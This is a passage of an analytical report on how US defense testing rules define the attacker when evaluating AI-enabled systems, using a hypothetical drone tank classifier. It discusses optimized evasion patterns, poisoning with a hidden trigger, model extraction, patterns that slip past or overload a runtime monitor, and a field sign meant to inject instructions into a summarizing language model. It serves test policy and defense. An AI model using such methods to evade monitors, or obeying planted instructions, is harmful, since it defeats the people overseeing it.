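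Finally, the guidebook treats an advanced threat as the right level for every system, so the manager of a cheap drone can't argue for testing it against only an amateur attacker. One good reason for the rule is that an attacker can use an unimportant system to reach an important one. The drone's tablet, for example, is presumably connected to a more important system.

A program manager might object, as with the laboratory, that no real enemy has such an advantage. Program officials raised similar complaints in GAO's 2018 audit *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, dismissing some test results as unrealistic.

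The complaint is fair if the testers report only that the team got in, but much weaker if they also report what they gave the team. Manual 5000.103 requires reports on developmental tests to include the use of white cards and the level of threat represented. Assuming that an enemy is already inside is also less generous to the attackers than it sounds. In its account of tests in fiscal 2022, DOT&E discussed *zero trust*, an approach to security that assumes attackers have already breached the network, and noted that years of its own work had supported the assumption.

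### Known enemies and known techniques

These arrangements determine what the attackers know and where they start. Their next steps depend heavily on what real attackers have done before. The team portrays the enemy specified in the validated threat, and the guidebook relies on ATT&CK for choosing and describing the individual steps. ATT&CK is a public catalog kept by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government.

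ATT&CK sorts attackers' behavior into tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given step, such as getting into a network or staying there unnoticed. A technique is a way to achieve that goal, such as emailing an employee a harmful attachment. A procedure is the specific way someone carries out a technique, such as one group's habit of disguising the attachment as an invoice. MITRE compiles the catalog from reports of real intrusions, so in the terms used for the drone, it lists observed threats.

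The catalog is still useful because it gives attackers, defenders and evaluators a common vocabulary. A test planner can use it to see that a team has tried eight ways of stealing passwords but no way of tampering with backups. It also leaves room for invention, because many of its categories are broad. One covers the exploitation of flaws in internet-facing software, so a team that discovers such a flaw just before the test can use it and stay within the catalog, even though nobody has attacked through that flaw before.

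Manual 5000.103 similarly combines past attacker behavior with threats that may not have been seen before. Test plans must include all relevant tactics, techniques and procedures "used by threat actors", as identified from public, commercial and intelligence sources, which focuses testers on what attackers have already done. But plans must also account for both the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, and testers must use both known and newly discovered vulnerabilities.

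DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*, an article on fiscal 2021, shows why testing against past attacks isn't enough. It describes how the SolarWinds attackers used novel techniques to get into commercial networks and erased signs of their presence, which gave them months of access. DOT&E concluded that the department had to prepare for such attacks and use red teams, which play the enemy, to check its preparations. A red team can't copy a novel technique from a catalog before the first victim has reported it, so it has to find one itself.

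### Finding an attack at a table

Testers can use inside knowledge before there is a system to attack. A *mission-based cyber risk assessment* is a study of how cyberattacks could stop a unit from doing its job. Under manual 5000.103, the program's cyber working group starts the assessment with the system's design, its known vulnerabilities, earlier test results, intelligence on enemies' capabilities and intentions, and the threat report if one is available. The group traces the paths an attacker could take through the system and estimates how each would affect the mission.

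The assessment must include a wargame that brings people playing the attackers together with defenders, operators and the engineers who designed the system. The manual's example of a suitable method is the cyber table top, which has had its own guide since 2018, most recently the Department of War's *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026).

At a table top exercise for the drone, someone playing the attacker might propose swapping the classifier on the laptop that loads it onto each aircraft. An engineer might reply that the laptop accepts only files with a valid digital signature. The attacker might then ask who holds the signing key. If nobody at the table knows, the testers have found a possible weakness worth trying to exploit in a real test.

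The wargame produces detailed attack scenarios and a ranked list of possible vulnerabilities, and the test team must plan tests to check them. The assessment is meant to inform later testing without limiting it, so the team can also try things that nobody raised during the wargame. The group can derive an attack from the system's design without anyone having seen an enemy use it, and this is probably the easiest way for a reactive threat to get into a test plan.

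A group that did this for the drone would probably discuss its classifier, since the manual's list of things to examine includes AI. The group must consider poisoning of training data and model parameters, model extraction, and "altered analytics and other attacks". These don't explicitly include evasion, the laboratory's method, but "other attacks" could cover it.

The manual defines a cyberspace threat as one that does harm through an information system, by means such as unauthorized access or modification of information. Stealing the classifier clearly qualifies, but on a strict reading, painting a tank to mislead it might not, because the crew never touches the drone's software and the drone takes the misleading picture itself. Cyber testers and camouflage testers might therefore each leave the painted tank to the other group.

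The team's inside knowledge also depends on the contract. The Department of War manual requires the working group to seek contract terms that give the government design information, access to the contractor's test laboratories and, where applicable, either the source code or the right to reverse-engineer the software. These terms don't explicitly include trained parameters or training data. If the army doesn't buy access to them, its testers may have to attack the classifier by submitting pictures and reading the labels it returns, while the institute works from a stolen copy.

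Under the manual, testers may not leave a component out of a plan, or change the plan, on the grounds that they know the component will fail. This rule would be especially helpful for testing AI. Without it, a program might skip the attack on the classifier because everyone expects it to succeed, and never learn how long the attack would take or how much it would harm the unit.

### Whether joint guidance has replaced the guidebook

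The department has been trying for several years to bring its developmental and operational cyber tests closer together, but no joint guidance appears to have replaced the operational test office's guidebook. In June 2023, the offices responsible for the two kinds of test presented a shared scheme at a webinar run by CSIAC (2023), a defense information center. The scheme covered contractor and government tests, including live fire tests, and allowed each test to reuse data from the others. At the time, the department divided cyber testing into six phases, and the last two were the cooperative and adversarial assessments.

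A DAU course description announced that new developmental testing rules, expected in spring 2024, would retire the six phases and some of their terms. A CSIAC presentation (2025) reported that a separate guidebook on developmental cyber tests had come out in June 2025, while the manual containing the new rules was still waiting for a signature. That manual, 5000.103, took effect on February 25, 2026.

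The manual applies to cyber developmental tests and does not replace operational or live fire testing, so the cooperative and adversarial assessments are still used, although the six-phase scheme they came from is not. The Navy's operational test force kept both assessments in the October 2025 edition of its cyber handbook (OPTEVFOR, 2025).

In March 2026, DOT&E promised to overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals with its partners, and to greatly reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. Combining the tests might give attackers better knowledge of the design, because they would work alongside the people who found its weaknesses. But testers could also find it harder to separate helping the program from judging it. The manual already directs testers to use adversarial tactics collaboratively in developmental tests, to make the most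 of limited testing periods.

### What the tests found, and how good the attackers were

GAO's 2018 audit reported that between 2012 and 2017, testers routinely found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development. In one test, a two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One program had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment.

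The testers often needed only fairly simple tools, and inside knowledge such as network diagrams adds little when an attacker can guess the password in nine seconds. GAO warned that the known vulnerabilities were probably a fraction of the total, because some programs hadn't been tested and the tests didn't reflect the full range of threats.

In fiscal 2025, DOT&E assessed the survivability of 12 systems. It judged six survivable, two partially survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, it judged 40 of 132 systems survivable, or 30 percent. The higher share in 2025 could be due to chance. If each of the 12 systems still had a 30 percent chance of being judged survivable, six or more would pass about 12 percent of the time. The figures also cover physical attack, so they aren't a pure measure of cyber defense.

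A system may also survive a test because the attackers weren't very good, and DOT&E has worried about this for years. MeriTalk reported that in fiscal 2018 the office found that red teams were having more trouble getting into some systems, and that a gap remained between the red teams and advanced persistent threats, the skilled and patient intruders who usually work for states. Three years later, the office's report described the red teams as "stretched thin by high demand" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2022). They lacked the people and resources to routinely imitate sophisticated attacks by a near-equal power, and the office asked for automation to ease their workload.

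In fiscal 2022, DOT&E again reported that shortages of staff and resources limited the department's ability to test itself against teams portraying state attackers. For fiscal 2023, it noted that military commands wanted more realistic threats in their exercises, which would require still more red team resources. Simple attacks remained effective that year, and some delivered by radio caused critical disruptions to missions.

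DOT&E's fiscal 2025 *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more trained testers and more red teams to meet growing demand. It also lists subjects in which cyber test teams need more expertise, including cloud systems, radio data links, and the use of AI and machine learning in cyberattack and defense. After the recent cuts to the test workforce, the office plans to study which skills are now missing.

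Even a good team may not be allowed to attack everything. The test limitations DOT&E found in fiscal 2025 included networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testing. The year before, DOT&E judged some tests inadequate or only partly adequate, partly because they did not cover all relevant threats, including cyber threats.

The guidebook calls for testing every system against an advanced attacker, but the department doesn't have enough people who can play that role. If a team short on time and expertise still breaks in, that is strong evidence of a weakness, because a state could presumably do the same. A failed attempt is much harder to interpret, since the system might be secure, or the team might have had only two weeks and nobody who understood the system's radio protocol. Inside knowledge helps compensate for limited time, but the team still needs someone who knows how to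 use a classifier's parameters.

### Patches and retraining

Most of the cyber testers' methods for granting access would work for the drone's classifier with little change. An insider could be a technician who copies the file, a nearsider could be a soldier who picks up a crashed drone, and a white card could simulate the theft in either case. The cooperative assessment could supply the architecture, the training data and the known weaknesses. The adversarial assessment would then test the painted tanks against a unit with soldiers, a tired operator and a hurried commander.

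The methods work less well after the attack succeeds. Cyber testing during development is a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting. Manual 5000.103 requires testers to finish verifying fixes before the final review that clears a system for operational testing. This cycle suits ordinary software. Suppose the drone's tablet crashes when a message is too long. A programmer adds a line that checks the length, the testers send the same message again, and the tablet ignores it. Other engineers can read the new line and see that it stops every message over the limit, including those nobody has tried.

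No single line in the classifier causes it to mistake a painted tank for a hay wagon. The contractor can add painted tanks to the training pictures and retrain, which may change millions of parameters. Suppose the old pattern worked in 60 percent of the test pictures before retraining and works in 5 percent afterward. By the standard that suits the tablet, the contractor has fixed the fault. But the test team might spend three more weeks with the new classifier and design a second pattern that works in 55 percent. The repeat test assumed an attacker who didn't know about the fix, a mistake that the studies of failed classifier defenses found repeatedly.

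To verify a retrained classifier, the testers have to repeat the search as well as the attack, which takes much more of the skilled labor that red teams are already short of. The testers also have to repeat some tests unrelated to paint, because retraining may have made the classifier worse in snow or at night. A software patch can also break other things, and the manual requires testers to check that fixes don't introduce new weaknesses. But a programmer can usually identify the parts of the software that a small patch could affect, and nobody can do that reliably for a retrained model.

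For systems with frequent software upgrades, the 2014 procedures had the operational test agencies assess the risk of each delivery and propose a suitable amount of cyber testing. An agency can decide that a release with ten changed lines needs only a short test, but it would have much less basis for deciding this about a classifier the contractor retrains every few months. Repeating the full search for each version may take longer than the retraining, while a short test may let the army field a version that nobody has seriously attacked.

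The manual distinguishes between *remediation*, which eliminates a risk, and *mitigation*, which reduces a risk that can't be eliminated, generally through measures outside the affected system. Much of the work on classifiers may have to be mitigation. The unit could keep a soldier watching the video, or send a second drone with a thermal camera whenever the first reports an empty field where tanks are likely. An adversarial assessment includes the soldiers, so it can show how much either measure helps, which a test of the classifier alone can't.

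## What the rules for testing AI systems say about the attacker

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to attack the AI model itself as well as the networks and equipment around it. Live fire testing must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Testers must also consider how an enemy could attack the system's data, model and sensors.

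Because the AI manual mentions sensors, it clearly covers the painted tank, which the cyber rules might leave out. The pattern on the tank deceives the model through the drone's camera. The program manager can therefore no longer argue that the laboratory's method is outside the scope of testing. The argument will be about how good the laboratory should be, and the manual gives testers little help in deciding that.

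### Four attacks, loosely defined

The glossary in Manual 5000.101 defines four of these attacks so broadly that a very easy test and a very hard one could both meet the requirement.

| Attack | Definition, in short | An easy test for the drone | A hard test for the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the data used to train, validate or test a model | Mislabel a few training pictures at random | Plant a hidden trigger, such as a white triangle, and see whether anyone finds it |
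| Interrogation | Querying an AI system to obtain information | Submit ten pictures and note the labels | Submit a million pictures and work out what the classifier relies on |
| Evasion | Deliberately deceiving an AI system, for example to make its results inaccurate | Hang a net over a tank | Paint a tank with a pattern designed against the current parameters |
| Extraction | Retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques | Pick out vehicle outlines in the drone's video | Build a working copy of the classifier from its answers |

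The definition of extraction is odd because it describes something an analyst might do with AI, while the other three describe things an enemy could do to it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published two months later, more usefully describes extraction as adversaries querying a system to reverse-engineer sensitive information. The manual doesn't define "counter-AI techniques", so a tester could include almost any attack under that term, but one reluctant to test more could treat it as a heading for the other four.

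The manual doesn't specify what the attacker knows, how long the attacker works, or how often an attack may succeed before the system fails the test. A team that does all the easy tests in a week and a team that spends six months on the hard ones could both truthfully report that the drone's live fire testing included evasion.

The manual can reasonably leave these levels open, because it covers everything from simple statistical models to large neural networks, in systems that might sort spare parts or guide a missile. Six months of skilled attack would be far too much for a simple parts sorter and might be too little for a missile guidance system. But the manual could have required each program to choose a level and write it down. Its list of what a test plan must contain includes the training data, model versions and test infrastructure, but not the attacker's knowledge or effort. A careful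 planner could still record these among the test's threats and limitations.

The manual is more specific about test methods, though its examples don't suit this problem well. Like the general test instruction, it calls for the latest science and technology, and names three techniques. *Differential testing* compares the outputs of similar programs and treats disagreements as signs of a fault. *Combinatorial testing* tests the possible combinations of input conditions, such as snow with low sun and a dirty lens. *Fuzz testing* feeds the system random and unexpected inputs to find what makes it fail.

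These are all good ways to find faults that nobody planted, but none of them, as the manual defines them, uses the classifier's parameters to look for the most damaging input. Fuzz testing resembles the random pixel shifts in the toy classifier, which did about a hundredth of the damage of the designed ones. The three techniques are only examples, though, and the manual also lists robustness against adversarial inputs among the things that test methods should measure. The text therefore gives plenty of support to a tester who wants to run an optimizing attack, but a tester could also cite the fuzz testing example to justify not running one.

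### Getting hold of the model

The manual is much better on access. Test organizations must work with the program manager so that contracts cover the training and validation data, the model's architecture and trained parameters, the training methods, and the developer's computing environment. The program manager must also ensure that the trained models and the rights to use them are available to the test team.

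This is nearly everything a white-box attacker needs, including the trained parameters that the cyber manual doesn't explicitly mention.

The government's stated reason for having access is to check the developer's claims about performance. A contractor could read this narrowly, because testers can check that the classifier finds nine tanks in ten by running it on some pictures on the contractor's computers, without holding the file. Designing a pattern to fool the classifier is more demanding, since the testers need to run it millions of times and work out how each pixel affects the result. The army's lawyers would be wise to include this use in the contract.

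Even a clear requirement may be dropped during negotiations. According to the Department of Defense guidebook on AI systems, standard contract language on "data" may leave out the data used to train and test a model, and standard language on "software" may leave out the model itself. The usual federal contract rules also presume that the government generally won't pay for data. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells testers to expect some vendors to claim that key data are proprietary and refuse to share them. If that happens with the drone, the institute could know more about the classifier than the army's testers.

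The testers should also attack the version of the model that runs on the drone, because the institute would attack the version in the wreckage. Engineers often shrink a model so that it will run on a small computer, and the manual directs testers to consider how this affects performance. Shrinking may also change the model's weaknesses. A pattern designed against the full classifier on the contractor's server might work poorly against the compressed one on the drone, or the other way round.

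### Pictures the contractor never sees

Manual 5000.101 divides the drone's pictures into four sets. The developers use *training* data to teach the classifier and *validation* data to tune it. They share a third set, the *test* data, with the government so that both sides can measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth set, the *independent* test set, from the developers, and it cannot contain any pictures from the other three.

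The independent set must represent real operations and include examples unlike those in training, to show whether the model still works when conditions change. It must also allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and it should grow over time. The program manager and the test organizations jointly appoint a trusted agent to help maintain it.

This is a sensible protection against a contractor who teaches the classifier to pass the test, but it does much less to represent the laboratory. Whoever assembles the independent set can include pictures of tanks under nets, in snow and painted with last year's pattern, but they can't include a pattern designed against the finished classifier until someone has spent time attacking that classifier. Keeping the test secret from the developer doesn't reproduce the laboratory's advantage of seeing the classifier before it designs the pattern.

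A large test set can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the testers do add painted tanks, and 50 of the 1,000 pictures in the independent set show tanks painted with a pattern designed against this classifier. The classifier gets 940 of the 950 ordinary pictures right and all 50 of the painted ones wrong. Its accuracy, the share of all pictures it labels correctly, is 94 percent, which would satisfy a program office that wanted 90 percent. If painted tanks made up half of the set and the classifier did as well as before on each kind of picture, its accuracy would be about 49 percent. The score depends on how many painted tanks the testers include, and no proportion is obviously correct, because the enemy will decide how many tanks to paint.

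The testers should therefore report the painted tanks separately. The manual allows this because it calls for additional measures suited to each system and mission. But its examples of how to judge whether a test was adequate are about data, such as how different the test pictures are from the training pictures and how closely they match the real operating environment. Neither measure would show that the attackers had worked for only two days.

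The independent set also loses value as people use it. After a bad result, the contractor will want to see the pictures that fooled the classifier. If the testers hand them over, the next classifier may do well simply because it has trained on them. The testers can replace ordinary pictures by taking a few hundred more photographs, but to replace designed patterns they have to attack the new classifier.

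### Testing again after a change

The manual does call for more than one test. Plans must state when and how often a model is retrained, and what testing follows. They must also track versions of the data and the model. Programs must identify which results to re-examine as the system or the threat changes, and set criteria for more testing after the system is in use.

The rules require testers to automate as much of their work as possible, including the security tests. This could ease the shortage of skilled people that makes repeated attacks on a retrained classifier expensive. A program that searches for damaging patterns can run overnight against each new version, though someone would still have to check that the search was working.

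One of the manual's safety measures could help the institute. Testers are to support ways of switching a misbehaving system back to an earlier version. Suppose the institute has a painted pattern that defeats version 3 of the classifier, and the contractor retrains the classifier to produce version 4, which the pattern doesn't defeat. A month later version 4 starts confusing cattle with trucks, so the army goes back to version 3. The old pattern now works again, and the institute may only have to notice that the army has switched. Going back might still be the right decision, but the testers would have to keep the old patterns and try them again before the army relied on the earlier version.

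The manual covers the system's users in detail. Testers must evaluate whether users can interpret and predict what the system does, and whether they recognize unexpected behavior in time to prevent harm. For the drone, testers would need to find out whether a soldier who sees a hay wagon in the middle of a tank column will check the video.

### The systems left out

Manual 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. The drone's classifier is a typical case. The manual explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI "and other advanced types of AI", and says it will be updated when test procedures for them mature.

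In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to choose a series of actions that earns a high score. The AI systems guidebook lists military uses including automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare. Generative AI includes the language models that now write reports and code. If the army added a language model to summarize what its drones had seen, the manual would cover the classifier but not the summarizer.

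This boundary is awkward because the manual's list of compulsory attacks would not apply to the summarizer, even though an enemy could attack it. For example, the enemy could leave a large sign in a field with an instruction on it, hoping that the system would read the sign and obey. The general rules on operational and live fire testing would still apply to the summarizer.

The boundary isn't entirely clear in the text either. Test plans must account for "hallucinations", which the glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. These are mainly a problem with generative AI.

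The exclusion probably still stands. DAU's change log lists no revision through April 2026 to the instruction that the manual implements. However, the department can revise a manual without changing the instruction. The operational test office has also promised to overhaul its manuals, which could end the exclusion.

### A validated enemy and a discovered weakness

Live fire tests of AI systems must also follow the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.99, *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024). The manual covers all kinds of threats, from shells to jamming, and provides two ways to involve the laboratory in a test.

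The more obvious way is through intelligence. Operational testers must represent the enemy's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action". A laboratory-designed pattern that hides every tank from every drone has a good claim to being "most dangerous", because it would be about the worst thing an enemy could do to the system short of shooting the drones down. But for the attack to be "validated", an intelligence authority would have to accept that the enemy might attack the classifier this way.

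The other way starts from the drone's vulnerabilities. Operational testers must use "known and newly discovered" vulnerabilities to try to disrupt a unit's mission. Suppose that during development, the contractor's engineers find a pattern that makes the classifier label a tank as a hay wagon. This counts as a discovered vulnerability, so the testers can paint the pattern on a tank and see how it affects a unit in the field, without waiting for an intelligence agency to report that somebody abroad has thought of it. The rule resembles the ones for cyber tests, but the manual it appears in covers both physical and non-physical attacks.

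This second way only works if somebody looks for the vulnerability, since a program that never attacks its classifier will have nothing to pass on to the operational testers. The manual helps here too, because live fire testing includes cooperative tests in which testers try to defeat a system's security features and other protections. If the contractor has fitted the classifier with a filter for painted patterns, the testers should try to get past it, which is close to the definition of an adaptive attack. However, the system's owner and the testers define the test conditions together, and an owner with a deadline may prefer conditions in which the filter does well.

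The manual also sensibly advises planners to consider families of threats when they assess the risks to a mission but lack details of particular threats. The drone's planners, for example, could reasonably list "a foreign laboratory with a copy of the classifier" as a family even if they know nothing about what the institute can do. The assessment must describe attack scenarios and recommend tests for them, and the planners must update it at each acquisition decision and while the system is in service.

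It is still unclear who would play the laboratory. Program managers must secure cyber red teams, which need National Security Agency certification to work on the department's networks. Teams that portray jamming and other electronic attack need certification from a military service. The same list has no equivalent for a team that attacks classifiers. The working group that plans the tests must include threat experts, and "AI-based threats" are among the examples, but including these experts does not provide a team with the computers, paint and three free months to prepare an attack.

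The working group can ask an intelligence organization to help identify criteria for accrediting surrogates. This may be the best chance to establish how good a stand-in laboratory should be. The criteria could include the staff's experience, the version of the classifier they receive and the computing time they may use.

### Average performance and the worst case

The two developmental guidebooks are advice, so a program can ignore them. They explain the technical problem better than the binding manuals do.

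According to the Department of Defense guidebook on AI systems, testers usually save effort by testing under a chosen set of conditions and estimating performance between them. If the drone's classifier finds 96 percent of tanks at one kilometer and 90 percent at three, they might assume a figure in between at two kilometers. This generally works for an aircraft's fuel use or a gun's accuracy. But a machine-learning model can change its answer abruptly after a tiny change in input, so it can fail anywhere between the tested points. The guidebook concludes that the usual method tends to make such systems look more predictable than they are, and misses their worst behavior.

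It therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. The usual designs may still be adequate for the average. For the worst case, it suggests sequential red teaming, in which each result determines what the testers try next. A program can do this automatically by trying a pattern, measuring how far the classifier's confidence falls, adjusting the pattern and trying again. This is effectively an optimizing attacker, and the official guidance treats it as an ordinary way to find defects, without requiring proof that an enemy would do the same.

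The same guidebook describes adversarial testing as the machine-learning counterpart of testing a complete system against enemy attacks. It treats the two as separate, so testers of a combat aircraft that uses AI would need to test its AI components against inputs designed to fool them and the whole aircraft against air defenses. The drone's testers should probably combine the two kinds of test at some point. A test of the classifier could show that a pattern works, and a test with nets and decoys could show how the unit copes with ordinary deception, but neither would show how the unit copes with the pattern.

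The automated tools are limited because they all depend on an accredited simulation. To try thousands of patterns, the program needs a simulated drone flying over a simulated tank. A pattern that succeeds in simulation may have no effect outdoors, so accrediting the simulation would require outdoor tests on many real tanks painted with the patterns.

The guidebook notes that *formal methods*, which prove things about a system without running it through examples, can sometimes calculate an upper limit on a trained model's worst errors. An attack can't establish that limit. If the drone's testers had both an attack and a proof, they could compare the errors the attack caused with the proven limit to see how much of the weakness they might still be missing. But such proofs usually cover small changes to the pixels, which don't describe a newly painted hull well.

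The guidebook also discusses *runtime assurance*, a design the drone's contractor might find attractive. A monitor watches the main model and switches to a simpler, more dependable one when it detects signs that the main model's answer is unreliable. For example, it might flag a picture unlike anything in the training data. Under the guidebook, testers should check that the monitor detects when the model is unreliable and switches in time.

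The testers would have to go further to account for an attacker who knows the design. The laboratory could look for a pattern that causes the classifier to make an error without setting off the monitor. It could also design a pattern that constantly sets off the monitor, so that the drone spends the whole battle using its weaker backup. A monitor that catches every ordinary error might still fail against either pattern.

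### Threat models, and what nobody knows about the enemy

Some of the guidebook's advice on attackers comes from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the department's central office for AI. The office recommends that testers write a threat model for the system, develop test cases from it and use automated tests to look for new vulnerabilities. It also recommends that they create adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool the model, during development and testing. According to the guidebook, threat models could be very valuable, but the expertise and cost needed to build them and keep them current are usually considerable.

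A threat model for the drone might be only a few pages long. It would set out what the institute wants, how it might get the classifier, which parts of the picture it can change and how much time it has. Keeping the document up to date would be most of the expense, because the answers change whenever the contractor retrains the classifier or a drone goes missing.

Like the official who defended taking down the test office's reports, the guidebook assumes that enemies read US documents carefully. It warns that public requests for bids can reveal gaps in the military's AI capabilities, and suggests keeping sensitive requirements in closed or classified versions. It would be inconsistent to protect the drone's documents from such an enemy but leave that enemy out of the test.

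The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems says that small, clever changes to inputs can easily deceive machine-learning components, that there may be no human operator to notice an absurd result, and that few proven test techniques exist for these problems.

The guidebook also acknowledges that data on how US adversaries would behave in a future conflict are unavailable, and that those adversaries try to conceal their plans and mislead observers. It lists the consequences for testing, including systems that prove ineffective because their builders relied on wrong assumptions about the enemy.

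The guidebook's main response is adversarial testing, with simulated enemies, a variety of attacks and repeated rounds that change as the testers learn more about the system. It also recommends testing each layer of defense. It acknowledges that the testers' assumptions about the enemy may not match real threats. This matters less when the testers attack the classifier itself, because a pattern that makes it miss a tank reveals a real weakness, whatever the enemy is like.

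The guidebook also recommends *automatic domain randomization*, which generates large numbers of test scenes by varying the light, weather, sensor noise and position of objects. It can produce far more variety than a person would think of, and it is a good way to test whether the drone copes with fog. It could easily be mistaken for an attack, but like fuzz testing, it isn't aimed at the classifier's weak points.

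The guidebook also calls for red teams after a system enters service. It argues that complete testing beforehand is often impossible and that some of the worst failures are very rare, so dedicated teams should keep trying to exploit the system while others monitor its performance. This would help with the drone, because by then the army would know how many aircraft it had lost and could give the red team the version of the classifier that the enemy probably has.

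The guidebook describes a flight test of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Before the test, experts used a structured method to work out how the aircraft's controls could lead to an accident. Although the aircraft had already been through the compulsory airworthiness and safety reviews, the experts found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. They were looking for accidents rather than attacks, but like a design-aware attacker, they had detailed knowledge of how the system worked and time to think about it.

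### Catalogs, tools and teams

MITRE, which keeps the ATT&CK catalog, also has a companion catalog called ATLAS, which lists techniques for attacking AI, such as poisoning training data and designing inputs to fool a model. Its case studies include real incidents as well as exercises in which researchers attacked a system to show that it was possible, so ATLAS depends less on observed enemies than ATT&CK does. A planner who cites ATLAS should check whether the evidence for a technique is a real incident, which shows that somebody had a reason to try it, or a demonstration by researchers that it can work.

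DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on the tools. Its GARD program, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, developed defenses against deceptive inputs, along with software for testing those defenses. A later program, SABER, aims to build a red team that can serve as a model for others, with the techniques and skills to assess AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions. The drone's testers lack this kind of team, although a single team couldn't attack every classifier the department buys.

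Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own directive on AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It puts into practice a set of ethical principles, one of which is that AI systems must be reliable, robust and secure. The US principles similarly require testing of a system's safety, security and effectiveness across its whole life. Both sets of principles are too general to specify whether a system must be secure against a camouflage net or against attacks developed in a laboratory.

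### Who decides how much is enough

US policy comes closest to a sliding scale, with more thorough testing for more dangerous systems, in its rules for weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. According to the Department of Defense guidebook on AI systems, a separate directive requires a senior review before development of such a weapon begins. Reviewers must confirm that plans exist to test it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that the testing will be sufficient for the harm that a mistaken attack or outside interference could cause. In a second review before fielding, reviewers check that the testing was adequate and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.

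The drone only reports positions to a soldier, so these rules wouldn't apply to it. If the army later connected it to a gun that fired without waiting for the soldier, they would apply. The classifier might be the same, but a pattern that made it mistake an ambulance for a tank would matter much more.

For other systems, the guidebook on autonomous systems suggests that programs document how much risk they will tolerate, and specify acceptable behavior, before deployment. The drone's program office might accept that an attacker with a stolen classifier and a month's work could hide one tank in five, but not four in five. The best time to write this limit down is before the test, because a program manager who has seen the result and needs the drone by spring may raise the limit to fit it.

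Manual 5000.101 sets no level for the attacker, so the people who write and approve the test plan must choose one. For programs on the oversight list, the operational test office approves the plan. An experienced reviewer there could reject a plan that tested evasion with only two nets and a tarpaulin, and ask for an attacker with access to the model. Since the staff cuts of 2025, the office has had far fewer people who could do this.

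A reviewer without a background in machine learning can check whether a plan includes poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction by looking for those words, but needs more expertise to recognize when an attack was too weak for its result to be informative. The department can't make up for missing expertise by adding more kinds of attack to the list.

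## Whether testing defaults to observed enemy tactics

A planner who read only the rules on validated threats could conclude that the laboratory's pattern has no place in the drone's operational test. The argument runs like this:

1. An enemy portrayed in an operational test must be a validated threat.
2. To validate a threat, an intelligence authority needs evidence that an enemy has a capability or will probably acquire it.
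3. An attack optimized against one system usually leaves no such evidence before the army fields that system.
4. So such an attack usually can't enter the operational test as a validated threat.

The conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because testers might still include the attack as something other than a validated threat. The argument also has a gap, because its second premise is about a capability and its third is about a particular attack.

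### Does the enemy have to be validated?

The first premise is largely true of the part of an operational test that portrays an enemy. Operational testers must represent validated courses of action, using validated stand-ins. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (Manual 5000.100, 2024) also requires planners to justify the threats they choose and refer to the threat report or equivalent intelligence. It describes the report's subject as "likely threat capabilities" and calls the report "critical to the focus and scope" of the test strategy. Planners who start from likely capabilities will tend to choose nets, decoys and jammers as threats.

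Test planners must refer to the threat report, but they can also test beyond it. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a reference page that still uses the threat report's old name, says test plans should show how a system performs against the threats in a validated document. It also says some systems should be stressed beyond their normal operating limits to check that the design is robust. A planner can run this second kind of test without an enemy in mind, but needs a reason to doubt the design.

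The premise that testing defaults to observed enemy tactics is weaker for live fire tests. The Department of Defense's manual on AI systems requires these tests to include evasion, and doesn't make this depend on what the threat report contains. A reluctant program manager could reply that the general instruction defines live fire testing by threats "likely to be encountered in combat", and that the AI manual directs testers to follow the general instruction. On that reading, a program could test evasion with a net and leave out the pattern as unlikely. The AI manual's requirement probably settles whether to test evasion, but the general definition still influences which kind, so the texts don't firmly support testing the laboratory's kind.

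Cooperative tests require almost no assumptions about the enemy, because testers try to defeat a system's protections and record what breaks. According to the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.99, on survivability testing, programs repeat cooperative tests for each acquisition decision, while whether and when they repeat adversarial tests depends on how they are buying the system. Every program therefore has to repeat the tests that are most open to the laboratory's method. If a cooperative test turns up a pattern that hides tanks, the operational testers must use it as a newly discovered weakness, even if no analyst has validated it as a threat.

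### What an analyst could validate

The second premise is true, but it requires less than it seems to. The Department of Defense's intelligence guidebook defines a threat as an adversary's "intent, capability and opportunity" to target, exploit or compromise critical US technologies, programs or information. This definition does not include the adversary's techniques. For the institute, an analyst might find evidence of intent in a defense ministry's orders for ways to hide tanks from drones, of capability in the institute's staff and computers, and of opportunity in a stolen file or in the number of drones likely to crash.

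Together these could support a validated statement that a foreign institute with a copy of the classifier could spend three months designing patterns against it. With that description of the attackers, the testers could design the pattern themselves. US intelligence agencies made a similar judgment about missile decoys in 1999, before the countries concerned had flown any. Manual 5000.100 also suggests this approach, since it has programs consider future enemy capabilities and threats unique to a system's AI components in their risk assessments.

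The rules permit such a statement, but someone has to request it, and the intelligence centers already have more requests than they can answer. Manual 5000.99 allows commercial threat information as a cue for working with intelligence agencies, so a tester who finds a published attack can take it to the centers, but the article alone is not enough to validate the threat. After the analysts agree, someone still has to accredit the team that will play the institute, under procedures written mainly for equipment.

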